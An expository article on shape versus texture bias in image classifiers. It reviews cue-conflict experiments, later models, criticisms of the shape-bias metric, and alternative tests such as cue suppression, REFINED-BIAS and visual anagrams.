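A network's failure on a silhouette is hard to interpret because silhouettes lack much more than texture. Geirhos and colleagues ran into this problem in 2018 when they tested four ImageNet networks on 160 photographs of objects and on altered copies. The networks recognised nearly all the colour and greyscale versions, but did much worse than people on silhouettes and fell even further behind them on edge maps. To find out whether the networks rely more on shape or texture, the researchers then built fairly natural-looking pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. The class a network names indicates which cue had more influence.

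### Painting a cat with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues made the cue-conflict images from the 160 photographs, each showing one object on a white background, and 48 photographs of textures. Both sets covered the same 16 categories, which were five animals (cat, dog, bear, elephant and bird), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and aeroplane) and six other objects (chair, oven, clock, bottle, knife and keyboard). An animal's texture was typically a patch of its skin or fur. A manufactured object's texture was often many such objects together, as in the picture packed with bottles. The researchers replaced any photograph that at least one of the four networks misclassified. Otherwise, a network might have ignored the elephant skin on a cat only because it could not recognise elephant skin.

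To combine the photographs, they used style transfer, which Gatys and co-authors had developed from their texture algorithm. Besides matching the Gram matrices of the texture photograph, it keeps the image's feature maps close to those of the object photograph. In simplified form, it minimises

$$L \;=\; \alpha \sum_{i,k}\left(F_{ik}-F^{\text{object}}_{ik}\right)^2 \;+\; \beta \sum_{i,j}\left(G_{ij}-G^{\text{texture}}_{ij}\right)^2$$

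where F and G are the feature maps and the Gram matrix, as before, and α and β set the balance between the two terms. The first term keeps the object's contours in place, while the second, which ignores positions, repaints the surfaces.

The researchers made five images for each of the 256 combinations of 16 shapes and 16 textures, 1,280 in all. In 80 of these, the shape and texture come from the same category, such as a bicycle shape with a bicycle texture. The researchers excluded these, so the scores are based on the other 1,200 images.

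### The experiment

Ten people viewed the images in a dark cabin. In each trial, they looked at a small square for 300 milliseconds. The image then appeared briefly, followed by 200 milliseconds of visual noise, and they had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The noise limits feedback from later to earlier stages of the visual system, which makes the comparison fairer to networks that pass signals in only one direction.

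The paper's main text gives the image's time on screen as 300 milliseconds, but the appendix gives 200. The appendix is probably right, because its totals of 2,200 milliseconds per trial and 47 minutes for the whole session fit only the shorter time. The protocol that the experiment followed also used 200 milliseconds, according to Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021).

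The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. The researchers asked participants to click on the category they saw and guess if unsure, and told them that no answer was right or wrong. The networks choose among 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the researchers mapped these to the same 16 categories using WordNet, a database that arranges words by kind. "Tabby cat", for example, counts as "cat".

When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. AlexNet did so 42.9% of the time, GoogLeNet (another early CNN) 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. ResNet-50 classified one cat with elephant skin as "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%, followed by "indri" (a lemur) and "black swan". VGG-16 may score so low partly because style transfer relies on a CNN of the VGG family, so the painted textures suit it unusually well.

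### What the score counts

These percentages are the shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias} \;=\; \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Suppose a network names the shape's category for 200 of the 1,200 images, the texture's category for 700, and some other category for 300. Its shape bias is 200 divided by 900, or 22%, because the score excludes the 300 other answers.

ResNet-50's real figures are similar. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, measured a shape bias of 22.3% and found that the network named one of the two cues for 67.3% of the images. That is about 180 answers by shape, 628 by texture and 392 by neither. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to the ratio partly because a network could raise its score just by getting worse at textures.

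As a control, Geirhos and colleagues told ten more people to ignore texture and click on the shape, and the results were almost the same as with the neutral instruction. Another ten were told to ignore shape and click on the texture. Their shape bias was still about 70%, so people find it hard to suppress their preference for shape even when they try. Deeper, wider and more compact CNNs also favoured texture, as did a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different photograph collection.

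In a further control, the researchers cut textures to the outline of an object instead of using style transfer. People still classified the images by shape, but the networks' texture bias was weaker. The researchers thought these images were harder to interpret because shape and texture are less clearly separate in them. Still, the result was an early sign that the size of the bias depends on how the images are made.

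### Which changes raised the score

The cue-conflict images became the standard test of shape bias, and later networks scored much higher on it. One of them is CLIP, an OpenAI system that learns from captioned pictures. It trains an image network and a text network to produce similar outputs for a picture and its own caption. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest, without any training on those categories.

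The scores in the table come from Gavrikov and colleagues, *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) and *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023). "ViT" stands for vision transformer, and ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 14 million images.

| Classifier | Training | Shape bias | Source |
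|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 22% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 45% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 | captioned images | 21% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| CLIP with a ViT-L/14 | captioned images | 60% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| CLIP with a ViT-L/14, fine-tuned | captioned images, then ImageNet | 32% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
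| ViT-22B | about 4 billion labelled images, then ImageNet | 87% | Dehghani and colleagues |
| Parti | generating images from text | 92% | Jaini and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion | generating images from text | 93% | Jaini and colleagues |
| Imagen | generating images from text | 99% | Jaini and colleagues |

Small differences between papers mean little, partly because researchers compute the score in different ways. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), for example, reports the median of its per-category scores.

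A network's architecture can greatly affect its shape bias. AlexNet and VGG-16 are both CNNs trained on ImageNet, but their scores differ by 26 percentage points. Transformers tend to score higher than CNNs. Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 networks in 2021 and found more shape bias in vision transformers than in most standard CNNs. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) also reports more shape bias in a ViT than in ConvNeXt, a more modern CNN, but the gap almost disappears when both learn from captions.

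A higher shape-bias score does not necessarily mean more human-like behaviour overall. In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021), ViT had more shape bias than the CNNs, but ResNet's errors were closer to people's when the researchers considered all errors. They point out that shape bias leaves out every image that a model classified by neither its shape nor its texture.

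ViT-22B has 22 billion parameters. Dehghani and colleagues trained it on a Google collection of about 4 billion images with 30,000 labels, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet. Its score of 87% was the highest any vision model had reached by then. Jaini and colleagues report 42% for a smaller transformer trained on ImageNet-21k. The two networks differ in both size and training data, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

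Model size alone is an unlikely explanation. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) compares two CLIP transformers trained on the same set of captioned images. The larger one scored 0.54, which was 0.09 lower than the smaller one. Gavrikov and colleagues also found a lower score for a CLIP-type model with 8 billion parameters than for a related one with 5 billion. More training data is a more plausible explanation, but it doesn't always raise the score. CLIP's ResNet-50 was trained on far more images than ImageNet contains and still scored 21%.

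**Language.** That ResNet-50 also shows that captions alone do not guarantee shape bias. *A Closer Look* reports a strong shape bias in CLIP models built on CNNs, which partly conflicts with this result. The type of CNN may explain the difference. In *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, the ViT and ConvNeXt models trained with captions scored 7% and 12% higher than their label-trained counterparts.

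Fine-tuning gives better evidence that the training task matters. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, a CLIP transformer named either the shape or the texture about as often as before (for 83% of the images, compared with 84%), but its preference switched from shape to texture, with its shape bias falling from 60% to 32%. As a share of all the images, its shape answers fell from about 50% to 27%, while its texture answers rose from 34% to 56%.

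ImageNet's photographs cannot be the whole cause of texture bias. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports that CLIP keeps its shape bias if fine-tuning on ImageNet continues to match pictures with text. Fine-tuning with ordinary labels does not always produce a strong texture bias either, since ViT-22B was fine-tuned that way without developing one.

Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, isolated the effect of language more directly. They trained small classifiers on the same labelled images with and without help from a language model whose weights stay fixed. In one version, an extra term in the loss encourages the classifier to represent two images as similar when the descriptions of their classes are similar. The language model plays no part after training, so the finished classifier has the same design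 as the ordinary one. This version moved the answers markedly towards shape on the researchers' own conflict images, as did a second version, which places a block of the language model inside the classifier. Language can therefore increase shape bias without extra photographs, at least in small networks.

### Classifying by generating

The highest scores in the table belong to systems built to generate pictures. Jaini and colleagues turned them into classifiers without further training. Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from an image with the help of a text description. To classify a dog with the texture of a clock, the researchers added noise to the picture and had the model reconstruct it once for each category, using prompts such as "A bad photo of a dog". The category with the closest reconstruction wins:

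$$\hat{y} \;=\; \arg\min_{y}\; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[\,w_t\,\lVert x-\tilde{x}(x_t,y,t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here x is the original picture, x with the subscript *t* is its noisy version at noise level *t*, and x with a tilde is the reconstruction for category *y*. The formula averages the squared difference over random noise ε and over noise levels, with weights w. Parti instead generates an image piece by piece, so the researchers could directly calculate the picture's probability under each prompt.

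All three scores fall within the range for individual people, 92% to 99%. Jaini and colleagues noticed that the diffusion models' reconstructions usually lacked the misleading texture, and suspected that learning to remove noise directs a model towards coarse structure. When they trained a ResNet-50 on images with similar noise, its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when they also added noise to the test images. But removing noise can't be the full explanation, because Parti doesn't generate images that way and still scored 92%. Image size may also have contributed to Imagen's 99%, since the researchers shrank its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine texture. Stable Diffusion's input was 512 by 512, so it didn't benefit from this.

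*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) supports the idea that learning to generate images increases shape bias. Its models learn to classify and generate images at once, and a weight α sets how much the generative part counts. Shape bias rose steadily with α and reached nearly 0.7 in the best hybrid, well above ResNet-50 but below Imagen and Stable Diffusion. Using the model's generative part to refine the test image before classification raised the score further for hybrids with α of at least 0.3, but made almost no difference when α was zero.

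A higher shape bias does not always bring higher accuracy. Jaini and colleagues also tested their models on 17 sets of unusual images, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs. The noise-trained ResNet-50 had a much higher shape bias than the ordinary one, but their average accuracies were almost the same, at 0.57 and 0.56. Adding noise at test time as well lowered the noise-trained model's accuracy to 0.43. When CLIP was given 80 prompts per category instead of one, its shape bias fell from 80% to 57%, but its accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.71. In the 2021 comparison, the more strongly a ResNet-50 had been trained on crafted noise, the higher its shape bias and the more vulnerable it was to ordinary image degradations. Rotating the pictures by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%.

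A human-level score also doesn't imply human-like vision. Of the models Jaini and colleagues tested, Imagen made errors most like people's, but people's errors were much more like one another's, and Imagen was considerably worse than people at recognising rotated objects. *Can deep neural networks learn biological vision?* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared the image regions that people marked as important for recognition with those that most influenced networks' decisions. Agreement was highest for a ResNet-50 trained on crafted noise and dropped steeply among more accurate networks, some of which exploited background textures. The cue-conflict test can't detect such differences because it records only which of two categories a network names.

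### Asking for shape or texture

A vision-language model connects an image network, often CLIP's, to a language model, so users can ask it questions about a picture. Gavrikov and colleagues showed the cue-conflict images to such models, most of them from 2023 and early 2024, and asked a multiple-choice question that listed the 16 categories. They also asked for short descriptions and used a separate text model to match each one to the nearest category. Average shape bias was 61.6% for the questions and 63.9% for the descriptions. On the questions, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision scored 64.1%, and OpenAI's GPT-4V was an outlier at 47.9%. GPT-4V also refused to answer for about a tenth of the images, but the score excludes refusals.

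Most of this shape bias probably comes from the image network, since the CLIP transformer that many of the models use scores about 60% by itself. Adding the language model changed the score by between −9.5 and +7.4 percentage points, but it made the answers more one-sided. In three models that allowed a closer look, nearly all the confidence went to a single option. For LLaVA-NeXT 7B, one of the three, the shape and the texture were the two most probable answers in only 17.7% of cases.

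The wording of the question can change how often a model chooses shape over texture. The researchers replaced the neutral question with "Identify the primary texture in the image" or the same request for shape, and also had another language model search for more effective prompts. The shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, was 68.3% with the neutral question, and the other prompts moved it as low as 49% and as high as 72%, with little effect on how often the model named either cue. The shift towards texture was much larger than the shift towards shape, and Geirhos and colleagues had found the same asymmetry in people when they varied the instructions.

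Changing the image affected shape bias far more than changing the prompt. Adding noise raised LLaVA-NeXT's shape bias from 59% to as much as 89.5%, and cutting the image into small patches and shuffling them lowered it to 8.4%, though both made the model less accurate. Prompts evidently influence how the model uses shape and texture, but they can't make it ignore either one completely.

### Adding shading and shadows

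Both ways of making conflict images can distort shape. A silhouette filled with a texture lacks the shading that reveals an object's depth, while style transfer can leave traces of the original surface or obscure the object. Mikayla Cutler, Nicholas Baker and co-workers avoided these problems in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* by starting from computer models of objects, whose surfaces they could replace without changing the shape.

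They took 100 3D models from ten categories, such as elephant, bird, mug and telephone, and rendered each in white from 12 directions. They then multiplied each rendering by a texture image, which gave the object a new surface but kept its shading and the shadows that one part casts on another. For comparison, they filled the silhouette of each view with the same texture. With 100 textures, this made 120,000 images of each kind.

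Shading and shadows raised the average shape bias of five networks from 56% to 70%. The networks named the shape for about 46% of images, up 11 percentage points, and the texture for 19%, down 8 points. People, who had unlimited time to name the shape, gained only 5 points and reached 92%. Some of the texture bias in earlier tests may therefore have come from images that lacked information about shape.

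An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had a shape bias of 56% on the filled silhouettes and 69% with shading, compared with 22% on the images of Geirhos and colleagues. It therefore mostly followed shape on these images, despite the original finding that such networks mostly follow texture. The two sets of images differ in their categories and textures, and the style transfer used in the original set repaints the background as well as the object, which probably strengthens the texture cue. Two other ResNet-50s, one trained partly on photographs repainted in random styles and the other on blurred ones, scored within about three points of the ordinary network.

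Of the five networks in the study, ViT had the most shape bias and Swin had the least, although both are transformers. Swin restricts attention to small windows in each layer, but ViT had also learned from about 300 times as many images, so either ViT's wider attention or its extra data could explain the difference.

The researchers then asked whether networks use shading to infer an object's three-dimensional shape. For people, shading made no difference when the object was seen from the front or in profile (95% accuracy with or without it), but it raised accuracy from 85% to 94% for views from behind, where the outline is less informative. Networks gained 12 percentage points on the familiar front and profile views but only 8 on the unfamiliar views from behind. Cutler and co-workers conclude that people use shading to infer depth, while for networks it is one more surface pattern that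 makes an image resemble their training photographs. The results fit that explanation, but people had almost no room to improve on the familiar views, so their gains are harder to compare with those of the networks.

Finally, they fine-tuned ViT to name the shape in images with shading, regardless of texture. Its accuracy on such images rose from 62% to over 97%, even when they changed only the last layer, which turns the network's features into a decision. So ViT already extracted enough information to tell these shapes apart before fine-tuning, but gave it too little weight. It is uncertain how far this extends to new objects, because the training and test images were made from the same 100 computer models.

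## Objections to the cue-conflict test, and tests that remove one cue at a time

Shape-bias scores vary greatly with how researchers make the conflict images. Burgert and colleagues argue that the original images favour texture for reasons that have little to do with how networks recognise ordinary photographs. They propose a suppression test, which weakens one cue at a time and measures how much accuracy drops. In their test, an ordinary ResNet-50 depends far more on local shape than on texture. But the result also depends on how strongly the test weakens each cue, and a 2026 study that tried to weaken the cues equally reached the opposite conclusion.

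### What the painted images contain

Style transfer gives a cue-conflict image colours and pieces of contour as well as texture. Burgert and colleagues give the example of a boat painted with the texture of chairs. A network that answers "chair" may be responding to the form of a chair's parts. The definition of texture that Geirhos and colleagues use allows for this, as with the picture packed with bottles, so the objection mainly changes what the experiment shows. The preference for texture that they measured may partly be a preference for local shape.

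Kim and colleagues found signs of this mixing when they compared which classes networks recognise well in different kinds of images. Networks tended to recognise the shape cue in cue-conflict images for the same classes they recognised in edge maps, but not for those they recognised in silhouettes. The shape cue therefore seems to consist mostly of local contours. Accuracy on the texture cue also correlated with accuracy on pure shape images, which should not happen if the texture contained no shape.

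Another objection is that the texture covers the background as well as the object. Since a typical CNN averages its features over all positions, a texture that fills the frame adds more evidence than an outline that appears once. Fenil Doshi and co-authors at Harvard tested this in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, using a version of the images with the background texture masked out. They scored 86 models with a stricter formula than the usual one:

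$$\text{score} \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}}\;\times\;\sqrt{\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{total}}}}$$

The first factor is the square root of the ordinary shape bias. The second factor lowers the score of a network that predicts the shape category for few images. A ResNet-50 that predicts the shape category for 180 of 1,200 images and the texture category for 628 has a shape bias of 22%, but scores 0.18 on this measure.

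Masking the background raised the scores consistently and substantially. It raised an ordinary network's score about as much as training on repainted photographs would have. The size of the measured bias therefore depends on how much of the picture the texture covers. We still don't know how much texture would be fair, because there is no natural way to equate an area of fur with a length of outline.

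The human scores may be inflated too. People answered by clicking on icons, and Burgert and colleagues suspect that these silhouette-like pictures steered them towards shape. This is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown because they did not repeat the conflict experiment with written labels. The icons could explain only part of the gap between people and networks, because the networks did not use them.

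A simpler reason for people's preference is that many of the textures are hard to recognise. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. The participants got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. They also agreed less about texture. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone gives the same answers and 0 when people agree no more than by chance, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. If people use all 16 categories equally often, a kappa of 0.29 means that two of them name the same texture only about a third of the time. People may therefore answer "cat" for a cat with elephant skin partly because the skin is not clearly an elephant's.

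Kim and colleagues also object to scoring only 16 categories, because the network's first choice may be outside them. When they allowed all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average CNN named the shape for 4% of the images and the texture for 21%. For ResNet-50, however, the shape bias was 18% or 19% with all the classes (the paper gives both figures) and 22% with the restricted set. The restriction hides how often networks name neither the shape nor the texture, but it hardly changes the balance between the two.

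The most fundamental objection, which would apply even to perfectly made conflict images, is that a network can follow texture when cues conflict without depending on it, as the two-cue example showed. Burgert and colleagues therefore measure a network's reliance on a cue by how much accuracy it loses when they weaken that cue. This method also works for images that style transfer can't sensibly combine, such as medical scans.

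### Weakening one cue at a time

For the comparison with people, Burgert and colleagues chose 50 ImageNet photographs for each of 16 everyday categories, mostly those that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently. They disrupted global shape by dividing each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the tiles, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 by 6 grid. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale.

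A bilateral filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours:

$$\hat I(p) \;=\; \frac{1}{W}\sum_{q} e^{-\lVert p-q\rVert^2/2\sigma_s^2}\; e^{-\lVert I(p)-I(q)\rVert^2/2\sigma_c^2}\; I(q)$$

Here I(q) is the colour of a neighbouring pixel, and W makes the weights add up to one. The first weight shrinks with distance and the second with the difference in colour. If a black cat is against a white sofa, the filter averages a pixel on the cat's edge mostly with other black pixels, so fine detail in the fur disappears while the outline stays fairly sharp. An ordinary Gaussian blur has only the first weight, so it smears the outline too.

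Twenty people took part. Each saw only one version of any photograph, shown for 200 milliseconds and followed by visual noise. They chose from an alphabetical list of category names or pressed a button marked "not clear". The table shows the accuracy of people and networks on the altered photographs as a fraction of their accuracy on the unaltered ones.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | With weakened texture | Without colour |
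|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP with a ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when the filter weakened texture, but nearly three quarters when small tiles were shuffled. People also did worst on the small tiles, but much better than the ResNet-50. CLIP came closest to the human pattern.

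The figures for networks depend somewhat on the scoring rule. Burgert and colleagues counted an answer as right only if the network gave the correct category a probability above 0.5. When they accepted the most probable category instead, the basic ResNet-50 kept 36% without local shape and 84% with weakened texture, so removing local shape still hurt it more than weakening texture.

The two ResNet-50s have the same design, so their difference must come from training. The modern recipe trains for longer and alters the photographs much more, and some of those alterations resemble the test. CutMix, for example, pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another, which creates the same kind of artificial border as shuffled tiles. The training settings in the paper show that eight of the networks were trained with CutMix, and all eight kept at least 44% of their accuracy without local shape.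 The four trained without it kept 42% or less. The networks differ in many other ways, so this does not prove that CutMix is the cause. But modern training may have made networks better at handling cut-up images as well as less dependent on local shape, a possibility Burgert and colleagues also mention.

Texture matters more when the classes are harder to tell apart. In a separate analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a basic ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy after filtering and 24% after the small tiles were shuffled. Local shape was still more important than texture for 88% of the classes, but the loss from filtering was nearly twice as large as with 16 categories. A network may be able to recognise a dog without fine detail but need the coat to identify the breed, which would explain the larger loss. The Chesapeake Bay retriever, stingray and bath towel were among the classes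 that depended unusually heavily on texture. Corn, zebra, guacamole and stone wall depended unusually little on local shape.

### Medical and satellite images

The pattern is different for other kinds of images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five medical collections and five collections of aerial and satellite images. To compare tasks with different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and performance on unaltered images as 1:

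$$\text{relative accuracy} \;=\; \frac{A_{\text{altered}}-A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{chance}}}$$

Suppose a network is 90% accurate on a ten-class task and 50% after filtering. Guessing would give 10%, and subtracting that from both scores leaves 80 and 40, so its relative accuracy is 40 divided by 80, or 0.5.

Removing colour did the most consistent damage to the medical networks, except on chest X-rays, which have no colour. This is unsurprising, since stains and skin tones are useful for diagnosis. Filtering caused moderate losses on tissue samples and blood cells, but had little effect on retinas and skin lesions.

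The satellite networks depended more on texture than the other two groups did, and filtering lowered their accuracy substantially on all five collections. Many satellite classes, such as fields and residential areas, are repetitive patterns without a characteristic outline. Removing colour also lowered accuracy, while shuffling lowered it less than it did for everyday photographs. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet reduced the losses from weakened texture or colour by up to 20%.

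All these networks had the same design, so CNNs cannot have a fixed bias toward texture or shape. They learn to rely on whichever cues are useful in their training images.

### Are the two kinds of damage comparable?

We can conclude that a network relies more on shape than on texture only if we know that the test weakened both to a similar degree. Burgert and colleagues checked their alterations with two measures of texture, contrast within small windows and the amount of fine detail in the image, and two measures of how well edges match those of the original. The bilateral filter left 55% and 49% on the texture measures. Shuffling the pieces of an image cut into a 6 by 6 grid left 21% and 15% on the edge measures. By these figures, the filter removed about half of the texture, while the shuffling removed around four fifths of the shape.

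The measures also capture little coarse texture, such as a zebra's stripes or the tiles of a roof, because they are tuned to fine detail, with windows only 11 pixels wide. The filter leaves such patterns mostly intact because stripes have strong edges. Shuffling can cut up patterns that are wider than an image tile, and the test then counts this as a loss of local shape.

Shuffling also adds false edges where tiles meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied the borders from a shuffled image onto the unshuffled one. With a 4 by 4 grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 81% of its accuracy with the borders alone and 55% with real shuffling. With an 8 by 8 grid, it kept 54% with the borders and 7% with shuffling. The borders alone reduced accuracy nearly half as much as shuffling did, although they also interrupt some real contours. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% with the 8 by 8 borders but only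 35% after shuffling. So the borders can't explain the whole result, but the basic ResNet-50's 28% probably exaggerates its dependence on local shape.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put both kinds of damage on a common scale. They point out that moving an image five pixels sideways sharply lowers the edge measures, even though the object is as easy to recognise as before. Their alternative measures how well the classes can still be told apart. They described each image by a fixed set of hand-designed features, without a neural network, and found the combinations of features that best separated 16 classes of unaltered photographs. They then computed

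$$J \;=\; \frac{\text{scatter between classes}}{\text{scatter within classes}}, \qquad \text{SDI} \;=\; 1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

J is high when images of the same class lie close together and the classes lie far apart. If blurring lowers J from 2.0 to 1.5, the semantic degradation index (SDI) is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues altered images in two ways, varying the strength of each. A Gaussian blur weakened texture, and a smooth bending of the image disrupted shape without creating borders. At similar SDI values, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from the blur than from the bending. They conclude that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, at least under these two alterations. Vision transformers generally kept more of their accuracy than CNNs under both.

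This is a fair challenge to the size of the difference Burgert and colleagues found, but it does not refute their claim about local shape. A smooth distortion stretches an ear or a wheel without breaking it up, so it mainly disturbs the overall form. A blur smears small contours along with the texture, and it left only 57% on one of the edge measures. A network that recognised objects only by local shape might well lose more accuracy from the blur than from the distortion, and Jiang and colleagues attribute that result to texture.

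The researchers fitted the common scale to only 800 photographs, with up to 512 dimensions per image, so some of the separation between classes can be accidental. Almost any change to the pixels would reduce that accidental separation. Three other measures of separability showed broadly similar trends, but it is uncertain whether equal SDI values mean equal damage to the information that a neural network uses.

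### How much of the dispute is about words

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues argued that texture matters more than global shape. In the suppression test, the basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy without global shape and 80% with weakened texture. These similar figures are compatible with a network that mostly adds up local evidence. Much of what Burgert and colleagues call local shape would count as texture under the 2018 definition, at least when many copies of it fill an image.

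The word "inherent" causes a second misunderstanding. The 2018 paper described the texture bias of CNNs as "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data", and showed that different training images could reduce it. Burgert and colleagues reject the idea that the bias is inherent, which the 2018 paper did not claim.

It is still unclear which local evidence networks use. A network that recognises a cat by the shape of its ears should cope with unusual fur, while one that relies on the fur should not. The suppression test suggests that networks use local shapes such as the ears, since fairly strong filtering of texture did only limited harm to performance. But the filter left about half of the fine texture and most of the coarse texture, so the test can't show how a network would perform without any. Settling the question would require texture samples that contain no pieces of outline.

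### Testing each cue by itself

Kim and colleagues' benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, comes closer to this, and none of its images contain conflicting cues. They chose ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clock and hourglass, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberry, cheetah and brain coral. They collected 300 photographs of each. For the shape images, they isolated the object, blurred its surface and drew the remaining contours in white on black. For the texture images, they cut patches from inside the object, away from its outline, and rearranged them.

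People found these images much clearer. The 66 participants got 99% of the shapes right (kappa 0.98) and 87% of the textures (kappa 0.80). Part of the improvement must come from the choice of classes, since a cheetah's coat is easier to name than the surface of a boat.

The benchmark scores the two cues separately. For each image, it takes the rank of the correct class among the network's 1,000 answers and averages the reciprocals:

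$$\text{sensitivity} \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

The correct class scores 1 if ranked first, 0.5 if second and 0.01 if hundredth. Scoring shape and texture separately makes it possible to see changes that the shape-bias ratio hides. For example, a network that names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that names 80% and 20%.

The table compares ResNet-50s that differ only in how they were trained. Stylized-ImageNet is a copy of ImageNet with every photograph repainted in the style of a randomly chosen painting.

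| Training | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape bias on cue-conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, basic | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| ImageNet, modern recipe | 0.83 | 0.67 | 21% |
| ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet | 0.73 | 0.51 | 37% |
| The same, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | 0.68 | 0.54 | 23% |
| ImageNet with strong crafted noise | 0.43 | 0.50 | 74% |

The basic ResNet-50 is about equally sensitive to both cues, which is consistent with Burgert and colleagues' conclusion that it doesn't depend strongly on texture. The modern recipe made it much better at recognising shapes, as in the suppression test, but left its shape bias unchanged because the network also got better at recognising textures. By contrast, training on strong crafted noise raised the shape bias to 74% but made the network worse at recognising shapes from their contours.

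Kim and colleagues consider their benchmark more reliable partly because it gives the results they expected. Four kinds of training that should encourage the use of shape all raised the shape preference it measured, and training on crafted noise made no significant difference. But in Burgert and colleagues' test, networks trained to use shape appeared to prefer texture. Kim and colleagues' reasoning is somewhat circular, because a benchmark should help test whether such training really makes networks use shape.

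Unfamiliar images are a problem here too, because white contours on black look unlike ImageNet photographs. The average CNN ranked the right class first for only 46% of the contour images, compared with 63% of the texture images. The two sets also contain different classes, so the higher score for texture might only mean that its classes, such as strawberries, are easier to recognize than shape classes such as hourglasses. Comparisons between networks are therefore safer than comparisons between the two cues.

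### The same pieces in two arrangements

Doshi and colleagues directly measured whether a network uses the arrangement of parts, which neither suppression nor REFINED-BIAS does. In their visual anagrams, the same 16 square pieces show, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another.

The researchers made the pictures with a diffusion model. At each step of removing noise, the model estimated the noise twice, once for the current picture with a prompt for a wolf, and once for the rearranged picture with a prompt for an elephant. They put the second estimate back in the original order and added it to the first, so the picture gradually came to fit both prompts. All the pictures show one of nine animals in black paint on a grey background, so that colour and surface don't reveal the animal.

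The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which a network recognises both animals:

$$\text{CSS} \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[f(x_i^{(1)})=y_i^{(1)}\ \text{and}\ f(x_i^{(2)})=y_i^{(2)}\right]$$

The bracketed condition counts as 1 when true and 0 when false. Random guessing would succeed on one pair in 81, or 1.2%. The first test had 72 pairs, and a later one with 1,440 pairs gave almost the same ranking of the 86 models, with a correlation of 0.99 between the scores.

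The best models scored nearly as well as people and were vision transformers trained with captions, such as SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, or without any labels, such as DINOv2. SigLIP's ViT-B/16 and the largest EVA-CLIP model both scored 78%, and a mid-sized DINOv2 scored 61%. A ViT-B/16 trained on ordinary labels scored only 24%, although its ImageNet accuracy was slightly higher than SigLIP's. ResNet-50 scored 17%. The BagNets, which can use only small patches, scored between 1% and 6%, so the contours that form where neighbouring pieces meet are not enough to solve the task.

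A low score may not mean that a network ignores arrangement. If ResNet-50 recognised 41% of the individual pictures, and its successes on the two pictures in a pair were independent, it would get both right in 17% of pairs. Some of its failures could occur because it was trained on few black paintings, which ImageNet's collectors mostly left out but which captioned web images include. Doshi and colleagues reply that even low-scoring models can recognise single anagrams.

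Better evidence comes from how the networks represent pictures internally. The researchers compared two kinds of pairs: different animals made from the same pieces, and the same animal made from different pieces. Every layer of ResNet-50 represented the pictures with the same pieces more similarly. The early layers of EVA-CLIP did too, but its later layers represented the pictures of the same animal more similarly. By the final layers, having the same pieces made almost no difference.

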